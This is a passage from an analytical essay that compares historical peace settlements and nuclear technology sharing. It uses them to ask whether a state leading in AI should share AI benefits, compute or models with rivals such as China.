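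East Germany is the best evidence that generosity was not necessary to prevent a war of revenge. The Soviet Union took perhaps a third of the East's industrial capacity and kept several hundred thousand soldiers there. East Germans resented their treatment. They rose against their government in June 1953, and the Soviet Union used tanks to put the uprising down. More than 2.5 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. But East Germany never attacked anyone to avenge 1945. Occupation was enough to keep the peace there, though it required a permanent garrison and left the population hostile. A state that leads in AI could not occupy a nuclear-armed rival in this way.

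Opinion in West Germany changed slowly. In American surveys of 1945 and 1946, nearly half of the Germans questioned said Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. In 1951, about two in five West Germans thought Germany had been best off between 1933 and 1939, and only 2% chose the present. By 1963, about three in five chose the present. Total defeat had evidently not been enough to change their minds. Two plausible reasons for the later change are growing prosperity and the coming of age of people who had not been adults in the 1930s.

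The Germans expelled from the east had the strongest grievance. Their party won 5.9% of the vote in 1953 but only 4.6% in 1957, when it lost all its seats. By then most expellees had found work, and West Germany had taxed people who had kept their property to compensate those who had lost theirs. The grievance had lost most of its political force long before West Germany accepted the new border with Poland in practice in 1970 and a united Germany confirmed it in 1990. Prosperity was not the only reason to give up the claim, however, because recovering the land would have meant war with the Soviet Union.

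Germany after 1990 is another partial test. The country had reunified, the Soviet Union soon collapsed, and the last Russian troops left in 1994. If only division or fear of Moscow had restrained Germany, it should have become more aggressive, but it cut its army instead. By then, two generations had grown up in a rich democracy inside NATO, so these restraints may have mattered earlier even though they were no longer needed.

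Researchers could learn more by comparing towns that received different amounts of reconstruction money, as they have done to study how austerity affected the Nazi vote. This might show whether aid reduced support for nationalist parties, but not whether it kept the peace, since every town had the same alliance and nuclear protection. Comparing countries would not settle that either, because the Soviet threat made the United States more generous and also gave Germans and Japanese a reason to side with it, which they might have done even with less aid.

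### An offer to an undefeated rival

The Marshall Plan was also the closest historical case of a leading state offering to include a rival it had not defeated. When Marshall announced it on 5 June 1947, he opened it to all of Europe, including the Soviet Union, which had already refused the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union had lost around 27 million people in the war and badly needed money to rebuild. The United States produced far more than the Soviet Union and still had its nuclear monopoly.

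Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, went to Paris in late June with a large team of advisers. He proposed that each country list its own needs and ask the Americans for help. Britain and France insisted on a joint programme, which would require governments to disclose their resources and coordinate their plans. Molotov walked out on 2 July. Three days later, Moscow explained to Romania why it had refused (*Telegram from the Soviet MFA addressed to Romanian Foreign Minister Tatarescu*, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1947). Czechoslovakia had already agreed to attend the next conference. Stalin discussed the matter with its leaders on 9 July, in a meeting whose minutes Kaplan and Mastný published, and Czechoslovakia withdrew the next day.

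Historians disagree about whether the offer of Marshall Plan aid to the Soviet bloc was sincere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Announcement of the Marshall Plan* says that Marshall expected Stalin to refuse, since accepting would have opened the bloc's economies to Western inspection. Marshall made the offer anyway to avoid seeming to divide Europe. Crafts adds that Congress would presumably have rejected the plan if the Soviet Union had joined. If so, Stalin would have been right to doubt that the money would arrive. But the Wilson Center's *Romania and the Marshall Plan* describes how Western diplomats tried to bring in eastern European countries, so the offer was at least partly sincere.

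American officials at the time, and the first historians of the Marshall Plan, took the Soviet Union's refusal to join as proof that it wanted to expand and had no interest in a stable Europe. Later "revisionist" historians saw the refusal as the natural response of a communist state that did not want to depend on American capitalism. In *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994), which draws on newly opened Soviet archives, Scott Parrish concludes that Stalin still hoped for a limited understanding with the West before the summer of 1947. Soviet leaders at first thought the plan might bring them capital, but came to believe that Washington wanted to use it to pull eastern Europe out of their control.

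That fear had some basis. Parrish finds that the plan was mainly a defensive measure to prevent economic collapse in western Europe, but that its designers also hoped to draw some eastern European states away from Moscow. The United States later used part of the plan's administrative budget for covert political operations in Europe, according to Oxford University Press. These features made a defensive programme look much like an attack to Soviet leaders. Stalin's own conduct was still harmful, since he was defending control over countries that had not chosen it.

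The conditions of the Marshall Plan forced each country in Europe to take a side. A government that joined would have to share economic information with the West, lower barriers to Western trade and give Americans a say in how it spent its counterpart fund. Stalin could not let his neighbours do this and still control their economies, so he made them refuse. In September 1947 he set up the Cominform, which tightened Moscow's hold on other communist parties. Communists seized full power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, which helped persuade Congress to pass the plan. That June the western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Germany had two governments by the end of 1949.

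In *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy*, Cox and Kennedy-Pipe (2005) argue that a more flexible Western approach in Paris might have prevented this division. Critics reply that this argument neglects the quarrel over Germany, which the four occupying powers had failed to settle that spring. The division had also begun before Marshall spoke. Communists had rigged Poland's election in January 1947 and forced out Hungary's prime minister in May.

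The Soviet interest in Marshall's first, vague offer suggests that the conditions mattered. Stalin might have had less to fear from an offer of money without inspection or a joint programme, and he might have accepted it. But Congress would almost certainly have refused to pay for it, and the aid would have strengthened a government that was taking over its neighbours.

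## Do lenient peace settlements last longer than harsh ones?

Lenient peace settlements have not consistently lasted longer than harsh ones. Many writers treat Germany's defeats in the two world wars as proof that generous terms keep the peace and harsh ones ruin it. But France got fairly moderate terms in 1815 and harsher ones in 1871, and both times about four decades passed before it fought a country that had beaten it. After the Cold War, Russia paid no reparations and received aid and a place among the leading powers, yet it invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

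| | France, 1815 | France, 1871 | Russia, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Returned to roughly its borders of 1790 | Lost Alsace and part of Lorraine | Fourteen other Soviet republics became independent |
| Payment | 700 million francs, plus other costs | 5 billion francs | None; received loans and aid |
| Occupation | Three years, out of a possible five | Until it had paid, in 1873 | None |
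| Seat at the table | Joined the other great powers' meetings in 1818 | Had no major ally until the 1890s | Kept the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council, joined the G8, stayed outside NATO |
| Later conduct | Fought none of the main victors until 1854 | At peace with Germany until Germany attacked in 1914 | Wars against Georgia and Ukraine |

### France after Napoleon

The countries that defeated Napoleon made peace with France twice. The treaty of May 1814 left France slightly more land than it had held in 1792 and imposed no indemnity or occupation. Nine months later Napoleon escaped from exile on Elba, and much of the French army joined him. After his final defeat at Waterloo, Prussian leaders wanted to take Alsace and Lorraine. The Duke of Wellington objected that France would keep trying to recover so much land, so the allies would have to stay armed. The second treaty, in November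 1815, took only small border areas but added an indemnity and an occupation by 150,000 troops.

The more lenient treaty of 1814 failed within a year, while the stricter one of 1815 lasted. But the first treaty probably didn't fail because it was lenient. The restored king, Louis XVIII, had put thousands of officers on half pay and withheld the income that the allies had promised Napoleon. The treaty's generous terms could not protect Louis when his soldiers preferred Napoleon. In 1815 the allies sent Napoleon to a remote island in the South Atlantic and left an army in France.

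Eugene White, an economic historian, estimates in *Making the French Pay* (2001) that the second peace cost France about a fifth of a year's output, counting the indemnity, the occupation and foreigners' private claims. That is not far below the quarter that Germany demanded in 1871. But France could expect its obligations to end, and could end them sooner by paying. It borrowed the money through the British bank Barings and the Dutch bank Hope, and the last foreign troops left in November 1818, two years early.

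That autumn, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia invited France to join their consultations on European affairs. They also secretly renewed their military alliance against France in case of another revolution there.

For several decades France mostly worked within these limits. It invaded Spain in 1823 with the approval of Austria, Prussia and Russia. In 1831 its army drove Dutch troops out of Belgium, which had recently declared independence, then withdrew under British pressure. But the settlement of 1815 remained unpopular in France, and Napoleon's nephew, who came to power in 1848, wanted to overturn it. Under him France fought Russia, Austria and finally Prussia. The moderate terms probably contributed to the long peace before these wars, but so did exhaustion after two decades of war and the monarchs' shared fear of revolution.

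### France after 1871

Bismarck argued in 1870 that the French would never forgive their defeat, however moderate Germany's terms, so Germany should take land that would make the next French attack harder. The land it took held about 1.5 million people. German troops also stayed in eastern France as security for the 5 billion francs France owed. Investors offered the French government far more money than it wanted to borrow to pay the debt, and the last German troops left in September 1873, about six months early.

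Bismarck then worked to keep France from gaining allies. In 1875, German officials alarmed by French army reforms hinted at a preventive war, until Britain and Russia warned them against it. In the late 1880s, General Georges Boulanger won a large following in France, partly by promising revenge, but his movement soon collapsed.

Germany ended the 43-year peace by attacking France in August 1914. Few French people seem to have wanted a war of revenge by then. The historian Jean-Jacques Becker examined schoolteachers' reports from that month and found that people mostly greeted mobilisation with surprise and resignation.

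Measured only by years without war, the harsh settlement of 1871 did as well as the moderate one. But the loss of Alsace-Lorraine made a lasting Franco-German reconciliation very difficult. When Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, Russia found a willing ally in France. German generals then planned for a war on two fronts that would begin with an attack on France, so a quarrel between Austria and Russia over Serbia became a Franco-German war as well. The 1871 peace helped to spread the fighting, though it did not cause that quarrel.

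### Russia after the Cold War

A country that falls behind in AI would resemble Russia in 1991 more than France after either of its defeats. Nobody had beaten the Soviet army or occupied Soviet territory, and Russia kept its nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia was left with three-quarters of its land and about half its people, and around 25 million ethnic Russians were living in other states. Western governments had not demanded the break-up, and in August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism".

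In April 1992 the leading Western economies announced a $24 billion aid package for Russia. Much of it was loans and export credits, and a planned $6 billion fund to stabilise the rouble never started operating. The International Monetary Fund also lent money on condition that Russia reduce inflation and its budget deficit. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who advised both the Polish and Russian governments, complains that the West cancelled half of Poland's official debt but refused Russia similar relief. Other economists doubt that more money would have achieved much while Russia's central bank was printing roubles to support failing firms and businessmen were moving fortunes abroad. Russian output fell by about 40% in the 1990s, and many Russians blamed Western advice.

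Russia did better in diplomatic standing. It kept the Soviet Union's veto at the UN, and in 1998 it joined the G7 group of rich democracies, which became the G8. In a 1997 agreement, NATO promised to consult Russia regularly but gave it no power to block the alliance's decisions. In 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and within two weeks it began bombing Serbia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval. Seven more countries joined NATO in 2004, including three former Soviet republics. In April 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members but set no date.

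### What did the West promise in 1990?

Russian leaders say NATO broke a promise by expanding. On 9 February 1990 James Baker, the US secretary of state, asked the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, or one inside it with an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would move "not one inch" to the east. President Bush's advisers soon dropped this wording, which would have left eastern Germany outside the alliance's protection. The treaty the powers signed that September restricted foreign troops and nuclear weapons in eastern Germany and did not mention the countries beyond it.

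M. E. Sarotte's history of these negotiations, *Not One Inch* (2021), supports part of each side's argument. Western officials offered such assurances in conversation, but Gorbachev did not get them in writing and accepted a treaty that let NATO extend into eastern Germany. West Germany also agreed to pay Moscow 12 billion marks and lend it another 3 billion. In 2014 Gorbachev said that the powers had not discussed NATO expansion in 1990, but that expansion had violated the spirit of what they told him.

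Sarotte is more critical of how NATO expanded than of the decision to let new members in. In 1994 the alliance started the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to Russia, Ukraine and the other former communist states. It let countries move closer to NATO at different speeds without creating a new dividing line. She thinks Washington gave up this flexibility too quickly by pushing for full membership. But Poland and its neighbours had strong reasons to want full membership, because the partnership did not oblige anyone to defend them, and leaving them out to reassure Russia would have made them the excluded countries.

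### Why did Russia go to war?

John Mearsheimer's *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (2014) blames the crisis mainly on NATO expansion, and also on the European Union's expansion and Western support for democracy in Ukraine. He argues that any great power would resist a rival alliance on its border, as the United States would if China formed one with Mexico. Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 supports his argument, since it began four months after NATO promised Georgia membership. In December 2021, before its full invasion of Ukraine, Russia demanded that NATO rule out Ukrainian membership and withdraw forces from its eastern members.

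Mearsheimer's argument is about security, but others emphasise resentment. George Kennan, a retired American diplomat, warned in 1997 that NATO expansion would inflame Russian nationalism and harm Russian democracy. His prediction deserves some weight because he made it before the events, though even if he was right about the outcome, NATO expansion may not have caused it.

Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Moscow, thinks Vladimir Putin mainly fears democracy, because a successful one in Ukraine could show Russians an alternative to his rule. In *What Putin Fears Most* (2022), he and Robert Person argue that Russian hostility rose after popular movements brought down governments in neighbouring countries, rather than after each expansion of NATO. Russia cooperated with the United States on arms control and Afghanistan from 2009 to 2011, although NATO had grown by twelve members since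 1999. When Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, Ukraine was officially non-aligned, and the crisis had begun over a trade agreement with the European Union.

Imperial ambition also fits much of what Putin has said and done. In a 2021 essay he described Russians and Ukrainians as one people, and Russia has since claimed to annex four more Ukrainian regions. Russia reacted far less strongly when Finland joined NATO in 2023, roughly doubling the alliance's land border with Russia. Mearsheimer's defenders can answer that Ukraine matters more to Russian security than Finland does, and Russia was already fighting a large war by then.

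Kimberly Marten argues in *Reconsidering NATO Expansion* (2018) that relations between Russia and the West would probably have worsened even if NATO had not admitted its first three new members. Russia would still have lost its superpower status and quarrelled with the West over issues such as the use of force in the former Yugoslavia. If she is right, Russians focused their resentment on expansion, but most of it had other causes.

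NATO expansion probably made cooperation with Russia harder and helped Russian nationalists. But Putin's desire to control Ukraine and his fear of its democracy better explain why Russia tried to take over the country. Nobody knows how Russia would have behaved if it had received more aid or had a realistic path into NATO. Barnhart's research on humiliation suggests that a fallen great power would attack weaker neighbours, but a theory of imperial ambition would suggest the same.

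### What makes peace last across many wars?

Statistical studies can include far more settlements than these, but they mostly measure how wars ended and what agreements contained, not how generous the terms were. Researchers estimate the chance that fighting will resume in a given year if it has not already. Small differences in this yearly risk add up. If the risk is 5% a year, peace has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If the risk is 2.5%, the chance is 78%.

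Suzanne Werner's *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) examined wars between states since 1816. Earlier researchers had emphasised whether a settlement resolved the original dispute and whether anyone enforced it. Werner argued that later changes in relative power mattered more, because they gave one side a reason to demand new terms. Generous terms might therefore satisfy a weak loser at first but seem inadequate once it recovers.

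Virginia Page Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, put more weight on the agreement itself. She studied 48 cease-fires after 1945 and found that peace lasted longer when agreements included measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions. Such measures can make an attack less attractive, make each side's intentions clearer and keep accidents from starting a new war.

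Even a strong agreement may fail if one side expects to get better terms by fighting again. *Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen, 2005) found that cease-fires were significantly more likely to fail when they resulted from outside pressure, and more likely to last when battle results had been consistent. Consistent results show both sides how another war would probably go, so they can agree on terms that reflect this. If outsiders stop the fighting early, each side may still think it has a 60% chance of winning, and there may be no deal that satisfies both. By this reasoning, a settlement can also be too lenient, because a winner that gets much less than it could take has a reason to resume the war.

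The kind of outside pressure used to stop the fighting may also affect how long peace lasts. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, compared similar cease-fires from 1914 to 2001 with and without such pressure. Cease-fires broke down more often after diplomatic pressure but lasted longer after military pressure, while economic pressure made no difference in the long run. Diplomatic pressure takes little effort, so the belligerents may doubt that the outsiders will still care once the fighting stops.

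*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter 2008) expanded Fortna's data to cover interstate wars from 1914 to 2001. It found that peace lasted longer when a war ended with a foreign power replacing the defeated state's government. This effect faded over time if the victor installed a puppet but not if it installed a democracy. The strength of the cease-fire agreement had almost no effect, which contradicts Fortna's finding.

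*Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?* (Chiba 2015) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Governments may put the most effort into agreements when they expect peace to be fragile, which would make strong agreements look less effective than they are. Chiba therefore estimated the strength of agreements and the length of peace together. Just after a war, both sides also broadly agree on who would win the next one, but later events can upset that consensus and make a strong agreement matter more. To account for this, Chiba let the effect of agreements change over time. With both corrections, he found that stronger agreements made peace last longer.

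Replacing the loser's government is a drastic way to seek peace, and it often has bad results. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke 2016) found that foreign-imposed regime change damaged relations between the two states more often than it improved them. The study covers interventions such as those in the Congo wars. Rwanda helped bring Laurent Kabila to power there in 1997, but he expelled its troops the next year and the two countries were soon at war. A new leader has to satisfy people at home, who may hate the foreigners who installed him. Even when peace does follow, the regime change might not fully explain it, because a victor can usually replace a government only after a crushing victory.

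Hashimoto, who worked on the study with Lo and Reiter, notes in a review for H-Diplo | ISSF that foreign-imposed regime change also greatly increases the risk of civil war. Foreign-imposed democracies often fail, as Afghanistan's did when the Taliban returned in 2021.

These findings complicate the historical case for leniency, because the two best examples of successful leniency also involved imposed regime change. The allies brought back a king in France in 1814 and again in 1815, and they remade the governments of Germany and Japan after 1945. Generosity may have helped, but the winners were being generous to governments they had chosen or shaped. France provides some evidence that regime change is not the whole explanation, since it did not fight any of the great powers for 24 years after a revolution overthrew the restored royal line in 1830.

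### Why would a winner limit its own power?

John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a winner can keep its gains longer by restraining itself. A state that has just won a major war has an advantage that will fade as others recover. It can often dictate terms, but it can instead set up institutions that limit how it uses its power, and in return weaker states accept rules that favour it. They have less reason to resist because the winner is less able to dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and thinks democracies can make such bargains more credibly because outsiders can watch and influence their decisions.

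Restraint can benefit a winner whose dominance is temporary. Suppose a winner can dictate terms worth 9 units of benefit a year for ten years, but only 4 a year for the next twenty, after the others have recovered. It would get a total of 170. If binding itself to rules brought 7 a year for all thirty years, it would get 210. But a state that expected to dominate for all thirty years could expect 270 from dictating terms, and would have no selfish reason to bind itself. Ikenberry's argument is therefore weakest for a leading state that believes it has a decisive strategic advantage.

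The political scientist Randall Schweller doubts that institutions do much to restrain a very powerful state. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), he argues that such a state can ignore them when they become inconvenient. Weak states may comply because they have little choice or need protection, as West Germany and Japan did during the Cold War. In 2003, the order that Ikenberry describes did not prevent the United States from invading Iraq without the Security Council's approval.

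A better test is how losing states behave once they have recovered. France had rebuilt its army long before it left Belgium in 1831, and Germany stayed in NATO after it reunified and the Soviet Union collapsed. Both had other reasons to cooperate, but weakness alone cannot explain their behaviour. Russia is a less useful test because it had only the right to be consulted by NATO, whose rules bound its members to one another.

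### When did leniency work?

Leniency worked best when the loser no longer had a leader determined to reverse the outcome. The victors removed Napoleon before readmitting France as a great power, and the Allies of the Second World War destroyed the Nazi government before rebuilding Germany. Concessions to Hitler failed because he wanted far more than the victors of the First World War could give. A leading state cannot remove the government of a nuclear-armed rival, so it has to judge whether that government's aims are limited.

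The winners also kept enough force to discourage a new war. In 1818 the four allies withdrew from France but renewed their alliance, and after 1945 American troops stayed in Germany and Japan. By contrast, the victors of 1919 eased some of their terms and lost the will to enforce the rest. France's long peace with Germany after 1871 shows that strength can sometimes keep the peace without leniency. But Germany relied on isolating France, and the peace became less secure once France found an ally.

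The timing of rewards also mattered. France ended its foreign occupation early by paying its debts, so a moderate government could show that cooperation brought results. German democrats in the 1920s won concessions too slowly to get much credit for them. Russia received some rewards quickly, including its place in the G8, but it had no agreed path to the security role it wanted in Europe. China likewise has no clear way to earn relief from American chip controls.

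## What could an AI leader share with a rival, and would sharing reduce the danger?

Benefit sharing means giving other states part of the gains from AI, such as money, services, computing power or models. It could make a rival less afraid of losing an AI race, but many of these benefits would also help the rival fight. Which effect is stronger depends on what the leader gives and what it asks for in return.

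### What could change hands

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. They have poorer countries mainly in mind. A leader dealing with a rival could also offer safety research or a vote in decisions. Very roughly, the options compare like this:

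| What the rival gets | Help to its economy | Help to its military | Can the leader withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Depends on the sum | Indirect, since it frees other money for weapons | Only future payments |
| AI services over the internet | Large | Limited if the provider screens requests | Yes, at once |
| Rented computing power | Large | Moderate, since the provider can monitor its use | Yes, at once |
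| Chips | Large | Large | Only future deliveries |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Large, if it has the chips to run them | Large | No |
| Safety research | Small | Usually small | No |
| A vote in decisions | Small | None directly, but it might block the leader's own military uses | Only by breaking the agreement |

Some of what an AI leader could share is harder to confine to civilian use than it looks. A government that receives $10 billion for hospitals can move $10 billion of its own from hospitals to missiles. A provider that rents out computing power can at least check whether a customer is training a large model. Dennis and colleagues mention proposals to build similar controls into chips, but say these need much more research.

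A leader has little to offer its closest rival that is both useful to the rival and easy to give up. An older model would still help most countries a great deal. But Chinese models are only six or seven months behind American ones, so a year-old American model would be worse than what China already has. To offer China anything it lacks, the United States would have to share computing power or something close to its own frontier.

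Safety research may be the easiest thing to share, because a rival's accident can hurt the leader too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. A simple lock reveals little about the weapon it protects, but Washington was less willing to share complex ones. AI safety has a similar problem, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Even so, Rendall and colleagues think collaboration would make whoever first deploys a superintelligence more likely to know how to align it, or make it pursue the goals its developers intend.

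### Copying models to a rival

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that a model is only computer code, so a country can give its rival a copy at almost no cost and keep the original. If the United States and China shared every new model, neither could dominate the other by building the best one first.

Either country could share an inferior model and hide a better one, so Goldstein and Salib propose that the two governments jointly fund the best AI laboratory in the world, formed by merging a leading company from each country. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each side. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models about equally, because having the same model would do little to reassure a country that could run only one copy for every 10,000 that its rival ran.

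This last condition requires the leader to give up much more. It can share a copy of its model and still keep the model, but if it has 75% of the two countries' computing power, an equal division means giving up a third of its share. It would also lose the extra time its lead gives it to prepare defences. And the joint laboratory would reassure the two governments only while it stayed ahead of any secret national project.

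A leader that refuses to share may protect less than it thinks, because ideas still spread through publications, products and people who change jobs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from this spread of ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as it got closer. These figures come from a calibrated model rather than direct measurement, but they suggest that a close follower gains a lot from the leader even without a sharing agreement.

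### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could share its technology on condition that the rival gives something up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses such a deal mathematically. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs. The paper is a preliminary draft and does not seem to have been published in a journal.

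In the model, two states do research that produces small discoveries. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Research costs money, and new technology sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

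In one numerical example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. A leader that hands one over loses 0.45 per period, and the follower gains the same amount. The deal can still benefit both states because the follower saves its research costs of 1 per period, each state avoids expected accident losses of 0.25 per period, and the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first.

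The two states will agree to this only if the follower is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and find that it occurs when small discoveries are frequent and fairly valuable, transformative AI is probably still far off, and the stakes are high. High stakes make the leader more willing to share because it is more afraid of losing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 a period to 1, the leader will not share at any gap.

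A follower that is far enough behind will accept a deal or give up if small discoveries are worth little. If they are worth too much, both states will race however far behind the follower is.

Careless sharing could start a race that would not otherwise happen. In the example, a gift that narrowed the gap from two discoveries to one would tempt the follower to compete. But an embargo that widened the gap to three would also cause a race, because the leader would no longer want to share and the follower would still find research worthwhile.

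Sharing knowledge can work in cases where payments fail. If the leader pays the follower to stop its research, the gap grows until the follower is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. A follower that foresees this will refuse the money. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the follower can always threaten to start racing again. In other cases, only payments work. One advantage of paying is that, as the gap grows, an unexpected event becomes less likely to bring the follower back into the race.

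Some of these deals can work even if the leader cannot see whether the follower is secretly doing research, because the follower would have to test its discoveries and an accident would reveal the research. If the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share knowledge on a fixed schedule. Real governments would probably want more certainty than this. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that when a technology has both civilian and military uses, inspections may reveal military secrets. A government might then prefer an arms race to being inspected.

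We can learn little about war from the model, because neither state in it can attack the other and the loser just bears its losses after the breakthrough. A real follower would care a great deal about what those losses were, and might not agree to let the leader win if it expected to be at the leader's mercy afterwards. The model also measures the gap between the states in discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries correspond to six or seven months.

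*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a different model, in which states can skimp on safety to go faster. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Learning about a rival's capabilities can reduce the danger if the rival turns out to be far ahead or behind, but increase the danger if the race is close. Sharing that brings two rivals level might therefore make them less afraid of domination but more willing to take risks with safety.

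### What happened when states shared nuclear technology

The most ambitious offer to share control of a dangerous technology came in June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the UN that an international authority own or manage uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear plants, and license the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *International control of powerful technology* that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence.

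The two powers disagreed about who should give something up first. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors while it was still vulnerable. The Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones first, then settle the details of inspection. The Americans would then have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviets were building a bomb. The Soviets were building one, and Stalin might well have refused any terms that stopped him. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and its opposition kept the plan from going further.

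President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in 1953, offered less. Countries would get help with research reactors and nuclear power but would have no say over anyone's weapons. Some of this help contributed to the spread of the bomb. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion.

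The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tied help with civilian nuclear technology more closely to restraint on weapons. The superpowers had at first agreed only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, some of which could have built a bomb within about a decade, objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. The final treaty promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology and required them to accept inspections. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect because these countries were close enough to a bomb to be worth bargaining with but not so close that they would refuse.

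Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though about 40 could build them. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to help with civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager cite a historian, Swango, who doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade of civilian help for a promise not to build weapons, because the United States did not commit to helping every member and helped some countries that stayed out. Many countries also had less need for a bomb because an ally's nuclear weapons protected them.

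Studies by Matthew Fuhrmann and others found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This may partly be because governments that want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Fuhrmann also found that countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate about whether sharing nuclear technology under conditions has done more harm than good. The evidence fits a mixed verdict, in which sharing spread useful know-how and the conditions kept some countries from misusing it.

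However, the treaty is a poor guide to relations between the United States and China. The superpowers made this bargain with weaker countries and kept their own weapons. They shared much less with each other, and the Baruch Plan, under which they would have shared far more, failed.

### The case against sharing

A deal can make both countries richer and still worry the leader. Suppose the leader's economy produces 100 a year and its rival's produces 70, and sharing AI adds 10 to the leader's output and 20 to the rival's. The rival's economy has then grown from 70% of the leader's to 82%, and the rival can afford a larger army. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. It matters most when extra wealth could win a war. If Fearon is right that a secure nuclear deterrent protects even a much weaker state, both sides can worry about it less.

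Yotov (2025) models two countries that divide their resources between producing goods and arming themselves. In the model, the leader has a reason to block a technology transfer when the technology gap is large, neither country's output is very secure, and the follower would struggle to absorb advanced technology. The first and third conditions fit China poorly, because it is only months behind and absorbs new methods quickly. They better fit many poorer countries, which are much less of a threat.

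Military technology is harder to share safely, because the prospect of a rival getting a new weapon can prompt a preventive war, as Bas and Coe (2011) show in *Arms Diffusion and War*. An American government that promised China such a technology might reassure Beijing but alarm Japan or India. A later American government might regret the promise and have to choose between keeping it and using force.

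A promise of rewards could encourage a rival to speed up. If the leader offers the most to the countries closest to building dangerous AI, a government that wants a better deal has a reason to get closer before accepting one.

The rival also has reasons to be cautious. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to depend on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and the supplier could then threaten to cut it off. A leader could also restrict technology that would have spread through trade anyway, then demand political concessions for lifting the restriction. Beijing has good reason to expect this, having seen Washington ban, allow and tax Nvidia's chips within a single year.

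The features that make a gift safe for the leader often make it unattractive to the rival. The leader can switch off an AI service at any time, so a rival that relied on one would have a new weakness. Model weights and chips would make the rival more secure but could also help its army. The best things to share are those that the leader cannot take back and soldiers can hardly use, such as the formula for a drug or a better crop that AI helped to discover. These could make a rival's people healthier and richer, but they would do little to calm a government that feared military defeat.

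Dennis and colleagues suggest that an extremely dominant United States might offer its competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. The more dominant it was, the less these benefits would threaten its position, but the less power its rivals would have to make it keep providing them.

### Was it a mistake to let China into the WTO?

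China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiation. American supporters argued that trade would make China richer, more open and easier to live with. President Clinton said in 2000 that China would import economic freedom, one of democracy's most cherished values, as well as American products.

Before China joined the World Trade Organization, the United States already charged it normal tariffs, but Congress could have raised them sharply at each yearly review. Permanent normal trade status, which took effect when China joined, removed that threat. In Copeland's framework, it improved China's expectations of future trade more than the terms on which it already traded.

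China's economy grew from about 13% of the size of America's in 2001 to about three-quarters in 2021, and its official defence budget rose almost tenfold. In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), John Mearsheimer calls engagement with China possibly the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history, because it helped create a rival of nearly equal strength. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who both later served in the Biden administration, argued in 2018 that Washington had put too much faith in its power to change China. The Communist Party kept its monopoly on power, and from about 2012 China became more repressive at home and more assertive in the South China Sea.

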